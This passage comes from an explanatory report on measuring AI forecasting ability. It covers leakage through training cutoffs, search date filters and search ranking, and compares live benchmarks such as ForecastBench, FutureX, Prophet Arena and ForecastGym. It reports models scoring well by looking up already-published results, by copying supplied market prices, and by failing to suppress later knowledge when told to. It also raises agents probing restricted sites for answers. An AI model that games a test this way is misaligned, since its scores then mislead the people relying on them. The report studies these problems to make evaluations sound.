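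The SEC took a very different view of an Estonian investment bank in *SEC v. Lohmus Haavel & Viisemann* (2005). It alleged that the bank had signed up as a client of Business Wire, which distributes company press releases, to get into the secure part of its site. Two employees then allegedly ran a program that found releases Business Wire had not yet issued, read more than 360 of them, and made at least $7.8 million by trading ahead of the news. The defendants settled, so no court decided whether finding the files in this way was fraud.

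Both firms used software to find a document before its planned release. But Selerity looked on a site open to everyone and published what it found, whereas the Estonian bank allegedly used a false pretext to enter a restricted site and kept the news to itself. Under American law, liability may depend on that pretext. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), the Second Circuit held that a hacker who misrepresents his identity to obtain information has used deception, but it doubted whether merely exploiting a weakness in computer code is deceptive. Guessing a web address like the OBR's would be closer to exploiting a weakness than to misrepresenting an identity.

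Finding the answer legally spoils a forecast as much as stealing it does, but legality still matters for how an agent should behave. A system that probes restricted sites for answers is a more serious problem than an inflated score.

### An album's first week

A model can also miss information that other people have. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results that four commercial search services returned for open prediction-market questions, and later had models forecast from them. One question was about an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000.

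A sensible reader of those pages would have bet against 50,000. Calling that poor reasoning would be harsh, since all the projections suggested the wrong outcome.

Tao and colleagues gave an AI model the outcomes and had it explain the cases in which forecasts did much worse than the market. The model attributed only a small share of the gap to misread evidence. It placed the album among the cases where the useful information was outside the text that search services index, in sales trackers, streaming counts or data dashboards. This is plausible because streaming services display running totals for individual songs, and the music industry pays for daily sales data. If much of the first week had already passed, a trader could have added up the numbers and been nearly certain of the outcome.

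Whether that signal was public depends on where it came from. A play count on an open web page is public by almost any standard, even if no search service returns it. A subscription dashboard could be public under section 58, which allows a fee, but it resembles the AutEx service that the SEC rejected. If employees of the record label were betting on figures from its internal systems, the signal was not public. The 99% price does not show which of these sources the bettors used.

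The explanations that Tao and colleagues used cannot separate these possibilities. They reserved the label "unknowable" for cases in which nothing public pointed to the outcome and traders were unsure too. This leaves no separate category for cases in which traders are confident because of private information, and an AI judge may assume that a public dashboard somewhere explains the price.

The models could not get the signal from the pages they were given, so the market's lead on this question may reflect better data rather than better judgement. For questions about running totals, organisers could save the relevant counters and dashboards along with the search results at each forecast date, then give the models those figures and see how much of the market's lead remains.

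## What a model can reach through its training and its search tools

The organisers of a retrospective test have to keep information from after the forecast date out of both the model's training data and its search results, because excluding it from one doesn't exclude it from the other. Even if the search tool returns only pages archived before last year's election, the model could still have learned the winner in training.

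### Why a knowledge cutoff guarantees so little

A stated knowledge cutoff can mislead a researcher. It may cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's preferences between its answers, and Paleka and colleagues point out that these preferences can carry a little newer information. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a model's effective cutoff can also vary between topics and sources of text, so no single date describes everything the model was trained on.

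Asking the model what it knows is not much safer. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. They then added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, giving the cutoff as November 2023. This time the model correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November, although officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November. This doesn't prove that the training data ran past October, because the press had already discussed a possible visit and the model may have guessed the date. But a model's denial of knowledge is weak evidence if one added sentence can reverse it.

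A model's release date is a safer limit because most developers leave its weights (the numbers that store what it learned) unchanged afterwards, but they can still update the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai website mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Researchers therefore need to know what the system prompt contained on the day of the test.

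Relying on release dates is cautious, and it sometimes excludes models that could have been included without harm. ForecastGym, the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, ranks a model only on questions that opened after its release. Its first questions opened on 14 September 2026, so GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released on 29 September with a reported training cutoff of April 2026, could not be ranked on them. Tao and colleagues tested it on them anyway, without search results. Its Brier score was 0.266, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, so it showed no sign of knowing the outcomes.

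Researchers can easily run this kind of test without search on any model. A very good score on questions that were hard to predict would suggest that the model remembers the answers. A poor average score is less informative, because the model could have remembered a few answers and guessed badly on many others.

### Telling a model to forget

The newest models have the latest cutoffs, so researchers have the fewest usable questions for testing them. Some researchers have tried to get around this by asking a model to pretend the date is earlier and ignore everything it learned about later events.

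Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tested this on models from 2024. They first checked that a model could recall a fact, then asked about it as if it were an earlier date. In one task, they asked for the exact dates of about 300 unexpected events, such as disasters, that came after the pretended date, so the model should have declined to answer. Even when told not to use later information, GPT-4o gave the correct date 38% of the time when the pretended date was a week before the event, and 3.5% of the time when it was a year before. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the correct date 98% of the time at one week and 72% at one year.

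In another task, the models had to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if it came within 3% of the real price. An explicit instruction not to use later information cut GPT-4o's leaks from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its answers and professional analysts' forecasts grew from about $72 to $491. A few extreme answers may account for much of that increase. Even so, the instruction did not get GPT-4o to make the forecasts that a sensible person would have made a year earlier.

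In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and measured how this affected their forecasting scores. About 200 of the questions were settled before every model's cutoff, and about 275 were settled after every model's cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups. Without the instruction they did much better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that models find it harder to suppress knowledge of heavily reported events such as elections.

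Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem either. When Li and colleagues asked the models to explain their forecasts step by step, about 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing after the pretended date. Models specially trained to reason at length referred to later events slightly less often than the others, yet they had a larger unexplained advantage on the older questions, at 0.097 Brier points compared with 0.067.

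Li and colleagues checked whether the older questions were simply easier by comparing two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions too recent for either model to have seen the answers, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek therefore led only where it could have remembered the outcome, which is hard to explain by question difficulty or general ability. The comparison covers only two models and one quarter, but it agrees with the results for the other models.

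### Search engines with a date filter

Even if a model learned nothing about an event in training, it can still find information about the event with its search tool. As a precaution, many retrospective tests have relied on the search engine's own date filter. Google, for example, lets users add "before:" and a date to a search.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well search engines' date filters work. They took 393 settled questions from Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They ran the searches on Google, limited to pages from before the day the question opened, and collected 38,879 pages. A language model that knew the outcomes rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (directly revealed the answer).

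A third of the pages contained information from after the permitted date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page had a major leak (rated 3 or 4), and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, these figures were higher, at 81% and 55%.

These percentages depend on a model's ratings, which matched human ratings for 76% of the 134 pages that people checked. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Even rare mistakes could matter, though, because each question had about 100 pages. If the model wrongly flagged one clean page in 200, it would flag about 39% of questions that had no leak.

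A forecasting experiment suggests that most of the leaks were real. El Lahib and colleagues selected 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 that each had at least one page rated 4. They gave different sets of pages to a forecasting model whose knowledge ended before the questions opened.

| Pages shown to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
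| Pages with a major leak, including the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that gave the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Clean pages barely improved the model's score, while a few leaking pages more than halved it (lower is better). Pages that revealed the answer still left the score well above zero, and adding pages with strong hints lowered it further. El Lahib and colleagues think the extra pages helped the model interpret the evidence and avoid overreacting to a snippet it had misread. The experiment shows how much leaks can help when they occur, but not how much they help in an average backtest, because every question had a known leak and the model saw the leaking pages without the clean ones around them.

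### How later information gets past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information gets past a date filter. The simplest is that website owners update old pages. For a question opened in November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Finance researchers have the same problem with company accounts. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, the American energy company, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest that draws on them uses numbers that no investor had at the time.

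Later information can also appear beside an old article. A search on the same missile question returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a box of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

A page's own date can be wrong too. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the filter returned a page marked as last changed in 2020, although its text included the fact that Finland had joined in 2023. Checking the dates printed on the pages would not have caught this error.

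Leaks are hardest to spot when a page reveals the outcome by what it omits. One question from 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened. A filter that looked only for pages announcing the outcome would miss this leak.

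Older questions had more leaks, probably because website owners had more time to update the pages. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Using recent questions therefore reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them.

### Old pages in today's order

Even if a researcher could remove every page with later information, the search engine's ranking of the remaining pages would still reflect today's knowledge of what turned out to matter.

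Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. An article on how the Electoral College works appeared near the top. Few people would have connected that date with American politics before a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The researchers also searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

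In the heart drug example, ten bloggers might have written about the regulator's decision before 12 June, with five expecting approval and five expecting refusal. After the approval, people link to the bloggers who were right, and a search engine moves those posts up its rankings. A model that searches a year later gets a page of confident predictions of approval. Each post is genuine and admissible, but the search engine's selection of them reveals the decision.

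It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Paleka and colleagues offer their examples as strong hints, since nobody recorded what the same searches would have returned in 2018 or 2019. Content filters do not help, because there is nothing wrong with any individual page. A researcher could rank pages by counting matching words, or with an older language model trained before the later events. Both would probably find useful pages less reliably than a modern search engine.

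### Saving the pages in advance

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by saving the web pages before anyone knows the outcome. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) at FutureSearch, a company that develops forecasting systems, did this for their retrospective test, *Bench to the Future*. At about the time they wrote each question, they saved tens of thousands of pages for it. Agents can search only these saved copies, using a tool called RetroSearch, so later changes to the live pages don't reach them.

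The tool did not remove the ranking problem. El Lahib and colleagues report that RetroSearch sent each query to today's Google and showed only the results for which it had a saved copy. Wildman and colleagues acknowledge that the order might reflect later events. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, in which each question came with about 10,100 pages and a typical agent read between 5 and 20 of them in full. The ranking therefore strongly influenced which pages the agent read, since it read at most about one in 500.

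A saved collection can also lack an important page. Liptay and colleagues had their strongest agent attempt 200 difficult questions eight times each. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had reasoned badly, an unlikely event had happened, or the decisive page was missing.

Saved pages don't control for what a model learned in training, so the questions are useful only for a limited time. The first edition's questions date from 2025, and most leading models now have later training cutoffs. The second edition has 1,417 questions that FutureSearch asked in October 2025 and resolved that December. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October when it answered them. FutureSearch has since produced a third edition.

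The method is still popular with developers because it is fast. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes running a new version of the company's system on 1,907 old questions within hours, for about $2,000, where a live tournament would take months. The company reports that systems rank in much the same order on saved pages as on live questions, which suggests that any remaining leaks do not greatly favour one system over another. It still treats live tournaments as the final test, because a team that keeps adjusting its system to the same questions can fit them too closely.

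### Having a second model read the results

Ma and colleagues let models search the live web but try to remove results with information from after a cutoff date, the day before the question resolves. Their framework, OracleProto, first applies a search service's date filter. A second language model then checks each result and removes it if the text mentions anything after the cutoff. This model is given the result and the cutoff date but not the question or the answer, so it cannot discard a prediction because it proved right. Ma and colleagues see that risk in an earlier system whose filter had access to the answer.

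To measure how often their filter missed later information, Ma and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the search results it had kept. Another AI model flagged 137 of them (1.37%) as containing a fact from after the permitted date. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had not flagged.

That is a good result, and the human check makes it more convincing than a model's audit alone. The auditing model could still have missed some leaks. If it had missed 3 in every 1,000 results, a check of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. That rate would mean about 30 more leaks in the sample, bringing the total to about 1.7%. The figure is also a share of search results, not questions, and an agent reads several results for each question.

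The filter does this by discarding a lot of evidence. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues gave four models the same 300 questions under three conditions. The maximum score was 100, and random guessing would score about 34.

| Evidence available | Scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| No search | 41 to 45 |
| Date filter and content filter | 56 to 61 |
| Date filter only | 72 to 73 |

Removing the content filter raised each model's score by 13 to 16 points. The best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark differed by only 11 points. A researcher who relied on the date filter alone could therefore report a gain larger than any difference between the models.

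But some of those points may have come from legitimate evidence, because the content filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results. Its instructions were to remove known outcomes, scheduled events, speculation about later dates, and anything doubtful. In the heart-drug question, where 12 June was the last permitted day, applying these instructions strictly would exclude the analyst's legitimate note of 8 June because it predicted approval by 30 June. The filter also made mistakes, such as removing a page from September 2025 because it misdated the page to after April 2026.

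Removing a page can make a forecaster look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that originally pointed to the wrong outcome and that a journalist later corrected. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but in the backtest the filter removes the article, so it can't mislead the model.

Some leaks happen even when the filter works correctly. If a report of the outcome appeared on or before the last permitted day, as with a question about the Monaco Grand Prix in "Live forecasting benchmarks and answers that already exist", the filter will rightly keep it. The wording of a question or the order of its options can also hint at the answer. Ma and colleagues add that they can block an agent's own web tools but cannot see whether a developer's servers run searches of their own.

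Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches by letting agents use a stored archive and also search the live web, with a screen to remove later information. This gives agents more evidence than the archive alone, but the live results still depend on the screen and on the search engine's current ranking.

### Recording searches while the question is open

Tao and colleagues handle timing more carefully. In ForecastGym, they query four commercial search services every two days while a question is open, and save all the results in the order they arrive. Models later read the saved results in that order, without access to the live web. The first set covers 150 prediction-market questions from September 2026 and contains more than 131,000 search results.

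The time of retrieval replaces the publication date as evidence of when a text existed. If a service returned a page on 20 September, the text existed that day, whatever date the page carries. The results are also in the order a forecaster would have seen that day, so later events cannot have influenced their ranking.

Publication dates would have been a poor substitute. Only 37% of the saved documents had one, so a filter that required one would have discarded most of the evidence. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had a date after the day Tao and colleagues retrieved them. Many of these were previews of sports matches, dated to the day of the match. Websites often replace such previews with the final score afterwards, and if the page keeps its original date, it will pass a date filter even though it contains the result.

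Tao and colleagues also tested what would have happened if they had waited to search until the questions were settled. For 60 settled questions, they took the last record of each and reran two of its searches, using each service's date filter to exclude anything published after the original search. A language model with access to the outcomes checked the results for leaks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the same results.

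| Results used | Results with later information | Questions with the outcome all but revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while questions were open | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, searched later with filter | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched later with filter | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with filter | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |

The date filters failed for different reasons. Exa's filter removed every result dated after the limit, but 61% of its results had no date and passed through. Serper, which supplies Google's results, still returned some pages with listed dates after the limit. Tavily gave no dates, so nobody could check whether its filter worked. A fourth service, Parallel, could exclude only pages from before a chosen date, whereas a backtest needs to exclude pages from after it.

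The 10% for the saved results is above zero mainly because some outcomes were already public when Tao and colleagues ran the search, as "Live forecasting benchmarks and answers that already exist" explains, and because the model that looked for leaks sometimes raised false alarms. Those false alarms may also slightly inflate the other percentages. Sports and culture account for 44 of the 60 questions, and final scores were among the most common leaks, so a set of questions about diplomacy might produce fewer leaks.

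Even so, the scores for Tavily and Exa are much too good for forecasts made without leaked information. In the full set of questions, prediction-market prices had a Brier score of 0.176 shortly before the events, and no model using saved evidence did as well. With Exa's filtered results, Gemini scored less than half that. The difference between Serper's 0.194 and the 0.224 on saved evidence could be due to chance. But the saved evidence came from Tavily, and on the full set of questions Gemini did worse with saved Serper results than with saved Tavily results. The comparison may therefore understate how much the leaks in Serper's results helped.

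The experiment also shows that what a model can reach depends on the search service it uses. About four in five of the pages that Tao and colleagues saved appeared in the results of only one of the four services. Changing the service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models they ranked differed by only 0.027 on the same evidence. An agent using Exa could find an outcome that an agent using Google could not. Organisers who let each agent choose its service would have to check every service.

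The 14,377 recorded searches cost only about $130. A bigger drawback of recording is that a separate language model chose the searches in advance, so a forecasting model cannot run a better query of its own. Tao and colleagues found that information missing from the records explained more of the models' worst losses to the market than misreading did. Testing a new way of searching requires collecting new evidence while new questions are open.

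The method also doesn't work for the past, because no one recorded what these services would have returned for most questions in 2024. Like the pages in Bench to the Future, a set of searches from September 2026 is of little use for testing a model trained on that month's news.

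## Live forecasting benchmarks and answers that already exist

Live benchmarks avoid having to reconstruct the past. Three prominent examples are ForecastBench, FutureX and Prophet Arena. They differ in who searches for evidence and whether models see market prices, which affects what a good score means.

### How the three benchmarks run

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench in fortnightly rounds. The original rounds had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two of the others. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the rounds of 500 in use by October 2025. Half are market questions, which the organisers take from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other forecasting sites. The rest are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates, using regularly updated figures such as share prices and counts of riots.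 A market question needs one forecast, but a dataset question needs up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

The organisers draw up each set of questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters when they take part. According to Karger and colleagues, AI teams receive the questions at midnight UTC at the start of the due date and have 24 hours to answer. A program checks for new results every night and updates the leaderboard.

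*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that do their own searching. Software gathers the questions and later collects the correct answers. By March 2026 entrants were submitting forecasts every Wednesday (*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, 2026). Agents give answers rather than probabilities. The questions have four levels of difficulty, from multiple choice with a few options to open-ended questions about volatile quantities, and the hardest level counts for 40% of the score.

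Prophet Arena uses events from prediction markets and adds 20 a day. Each event contains one or more yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular team will win a basketball championship. The organisers schedule several forecasts before an event resolves (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). A single search agent collects news for each event, and every model receives the same news and market prices. Differences in scores should therefore come from how the models use evidence rather than how well they search.

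### Why a live test is hard to cheat

The argument for live testing is strong because models forecast events that have not happened yet, so no document can record the outcomes. A model cannot have memorised them, a search engine cannot return them, and a developer who wants to cheat cannot train a model on them. This holds whatever the model's training cutoff and however badly date filters work.

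Outsiders can also check the test easily, because they need to know when the forecast arrived and when the event happened but don't need to see the training data, which developers rarely publish. Search rankings can't reflect later events, because those events haven't happened when the forecast is made.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, writes that ForecastBench carries "no risk of training contamination". This is true for any outcome that arises after a model's training ends. *FutureX* makes the broader claim that its automated process works by "eliminating data contamination", which is false if an agent can look up the answer before forecasts close. Karger and colleagues argue that leaks are impossible when a question resolves in the future, but this fails for the same reason.

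### Unresolved but already known

An inflation figure that a statistics office has calculated but not yet published is still a fair forecasting target, like the committee's private vote in the heart drug example. Ma and colleagues take the same view.

Other questions cover a period that has almost ended when models receive them. Bastani and colleagues list one from the ForecastBench round of 28 September 2025, on whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between 2 June and 30 September. Only two days remained after the forecast date, so anyone who could look up the casualties so far could have been almost certain of the answer.

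Dataset questions can have the same problem. One template compares the number of riots in the Philippines during the 30 days before a chosen date with the earlier average. When that date is a week after the forecast, 23 of the 30 days have already passed, so a system that finds the counts for those days only has to predict the last seven.

Such questions may be common. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A price of 97% means that traders had little doubt about the outcome, but it does not prove that the outcome is public, since some future events are very likely.

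Tao and colleagues tried to avoid such questions in ForecastGym by dropping markets priced below 10% or above 90%, dropping those closing within 48 hours, and ending evidence collection before each event began. But their AI judge still flagged 6 of the 60 settled questions it checked (10%) as all but revealed. Most of these were results that were already public, such as a review score already above the required threshold, or false alarms, such as an article about an earlier match. Tao and colleagues do not give a count for each, so the true rate of revealed answers could be well below 10%. The sample is also small, so even if all six flags were correct, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%.

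One ForecastGym question shows how hard these cases can be to classify. The models had to forecast whether a new release would get a Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, above 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after the release. All the models raised their forecasts sharply, while the market price stayed below 50%. The answer was "yes". Tao and colleagues present this as a success for retrieval, because the models used public information before traders did.

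Whether it was also a success for forecasting depends on the rule for resolving the question. If the final score counted, the models still had something to predict, because an average can fall as more reviews come in. If the score only had to exceed 90 once, they had already read the answer. A running total of casualties, by contrast, cannot fall below a threshold it has crossed, barring corrections.

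Sometimes a public rule nearly answers a question without anyone reporting the outcome. ForecastGym also had a question on whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when official limits allowed at most 226, so the answer would be yes only if exactly 226 passed through. The market gave this a 6% chance. Three of the four models gave it between 43% and 60%, although all of them had read about the limits. A model that inferred from the limits that a yes was unlikely would have deserved its good score.

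### The Monaco Grand Prix

OracleProto, the retrospective test by Ma and colleagues, includes a question whose answer was published before its recorded resolution date. The question asked which drivers would finish in the top three at the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded resolution date was 8 June, so the test let models read anything published through 7 June. A race report naming the top three appeared on 7 June.

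Ma and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex three times at each of two settings. At its default setting, the model did not search. It chose three drivers based on the general strength of drivers and teams, and got no credit in any attempt. At the "low" reasoning setting, it searched twice, the second time for the Monaco results. It found the report and answered perfectly in all three attempts.

The test relied on the false assumption that nobody could know the result until the day it was recorded. Ma and colleagues kept the question in the benchmark and disclosed the problem, because removing questions after seeing the models' answers would have changed what the benchmark measured.

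This question accounts for about 0.6 of the 7.1 points by which the low setting beat the default setting overall. One such mistake has little effect in a test of 300 questions, but several could change the ranking of closely matched models.

The same gap can arise in a live test. ForecastBench's organisers fix their questions ten days before forecasts are due, so they have to remove any whose answers come out in the meantime. Results can also appear during the 24-hour submission window. If a question concerns a match that ends at 8 p.m. UTC on the due date, a team that submits at 11 p.m. can look up the winner that a team submitting at 9 a.m. had to predict.

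Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts made within three hours of an event's resolution because, they argue, late forecasts mostly reflect access to breaking news. But they define an event as resolved when the last of its questions resolves. One of their example events covers which people President Trump would officially meet in 2025. A meeting with Emmanuel Macron in the spring would answer one question months before the event resolved. Unless the organisers remove answered questions, a model could read about the meeting and still submit its forecast long before the three-hour cutoff.

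Metaculus uses a much shorter window in its tournaments for AI forecasters, releasing questions one at a time and closing each after 90 minutes. This leaves little time for an outcome to emerge while a question is open, but it does not help if the answer was already public when the question opened. To rule that out, organisers writing a question have to look for the earliest time the answer could be disclosed and close forecasts before then.

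### Copying the crowd

A model can also find other people's forecasts. In OracleProto's question on the 2026 Champions League finalists, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus relied partly on betting assessments and a forecast by the sports data company Opta that favoured Arsenal and Bayern Munich. It chose those two teams in two of its three attempts, but the finalists were Arsenal and Paris Saint-Germain. Such forecasts are legitimate evidence, but if these had been right, the model would have received full credit for repeating them.

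ForecastBench makes copying easier because, on its tournament leaderboard, which allows search and other tools, the organisers supply the market price from the day they drew up the questions. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked first among the AI models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, and that it had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

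The supplied price is ten days old by the due date, so a system with web access can do better by fetching the current one. Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that it would be surprised if other entrants had not found this shortcut. The company has an interest in the comparison because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, and it offers no direct evidence that they found it. But its later post cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. For one decision, the system's explanation was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

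### The copier line

ForecastBench's scoring takes some account of market prices. Models answer different questions at different times, so the organisers adjust each score for difficulty. On the tournament leaderboard, they measure the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the due date:

Adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

Here p is the model's forecast and y is the outcome, as in the Brier score, and m is the due-date price. A negative score means the model did better than the market. If the price is 60%, the model's forecast is 80% and the event happens, the score is 0.04 − 0.16, or −0.12. A model that copies the due-date price always scores zero.

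This adjustment also removes most of the benefit of reading a published answer if traders have read it too. If the price has reached 99%, a model that answers 100% gains only 0.0001. It fails to do so when the market is slow to react, as it was with the Metascore. If the price is still at 45% when a model reads the answer, the model gains about 0.30. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty statistically from forecasters' results.

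The leaderboard converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index, where higher is better. Dominus calculated the index score a forecaster would get by copying prices, and proposed that the organisers draw it on the leaderboard as a "copier line".

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi, the top AI system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
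| Copying the price supplied ten days earlier | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the supplied price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench's organisers run their own models twice on the same questions, with and without the supplied price. Without the price, the models did little better than someone who always answers 50%. They improved greatly when given the price, but would have done better still by submitting it unchanged. Across the whole leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than someone copying the supplied price.

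Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually, and describes 442 as doing significantly worse than the price they were shown. That overstates the result, because the test compared them with the due-date price, which was ten days newer. A forecaster who copied the price they were shown would also do worse than the due-date price on average, and with enough questions would be counted among the 442.

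None of the 527 did significantly better than the due-date price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters did significantly better without the correction, and Dominus considers it fair to test these two separately because other people had already singled them out. But the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved questions. They had also seen the supplied prices, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed "about right".

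It is hard to tell from the forecasts alone which systems copied the market price. One anonymous entry came within half a percentage point of it on 67% of questions. But many prices are close to 0% or 100%, and two independent forecasters may both say 1% when an event is very unlikely. So Dominus makes no claim about how any system reached its forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published a reply to the copier line, but in answer to Dominus's questions about the scoring, it said that the due-date price is the right comparison for tournament entrants because they can use tools. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the most accurate complete system, since a system that can fetch today's price should be able to improve on it. The institute had also cautioned in July that its results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than surpassing them,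 and it planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

A copier line would also make scores from different dates easier to interpret. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts and their performance relative to the market was the same on both dates. The index fell because the average market question in the pool had become harder, which also lowered the score for copying the due-date price from 76.3 to 72.3.

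### Measuring what a model adds

Prophet Arena includes a similar comparison. Yang and colleagues score the market price as if it were another forecaster on 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. The price had a Brier score of 0.187. Of the five models they highlight, only GPT-5 did better, at 0.184, a difference well within the margin of error. Since all the models could see the price, scores close to 0.187 are weak evidence of independent skill. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models with one another, because they all had the same evidence.

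A FutureX score measures searching and reasoning together. This is useful for choosing an agent, but the score alone cannot show whether the agent reasoned to its answer or repeated a bookmaker's favourite.

ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard comes closer to measuring what a model can do alone, because models there get neither market prices nor tools. It is a weaker guide to how they would perform in practice, where they could search. The Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire this leaderboard. If it does, the paired runs with and without prices will become more useful, provided the Institute continues them.

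ForecastGym gives models evidence but hides search results that show the question's own market price, about 6.5% of all results. Its models can therefore use the news without copying the market, although they may still read experts' forecasts. In a separate trading experiment, Tao and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash see the price. It typically moved about halfway from its own forecast to the market's. This improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

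Tao and colleagues then tested whether the models' forecasts added anything to the market price. They averaged the four models' forecasts and combined the result with the market price, giving the price 80% of the weight. If the models had useful information or judgement that traders lacked, the combination could have beaten the market even though each model did worse alone. On each question's last forecast, the combination scored 0.179, against 0.176 for the market price alone.

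## Live benchmarks of coding, mathematics and research ability

The answers to coding and mathematics problems don't depend on future events, so a problem can be unfair on the day its author writes it if someone has already solved it or a very similar one, perhaps decades ago.

### Testing on new problems

Several benchmarks limit this danger by using problems newer than the models' training data. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) bases its questions on recent mathematics contests, research papers and datasets, and a program marks the answers. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole test changes roughly every six months. At any time, about half the questions are more than three months old, and a recent model may have trained on them. The LiveBench paper's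 title originally called the benchmark "contamination-free" but now calls it "contamination-limited".

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) continually adds programming problems and records when each one appeared, so researchers can score a model on only the problems that appeared after its knowledge cutoff. It also reports signs that some models had been overfitted to HumanEval, an older set of programming problems.

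For *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on student mathematics contests, whose organisers vet problems for originality. They ran the tests within a few hours or days of each contest and flagged any model released after the contest. A developer could in theory have trained a model on the new problems in those hours or days, but training usually takes much longer.

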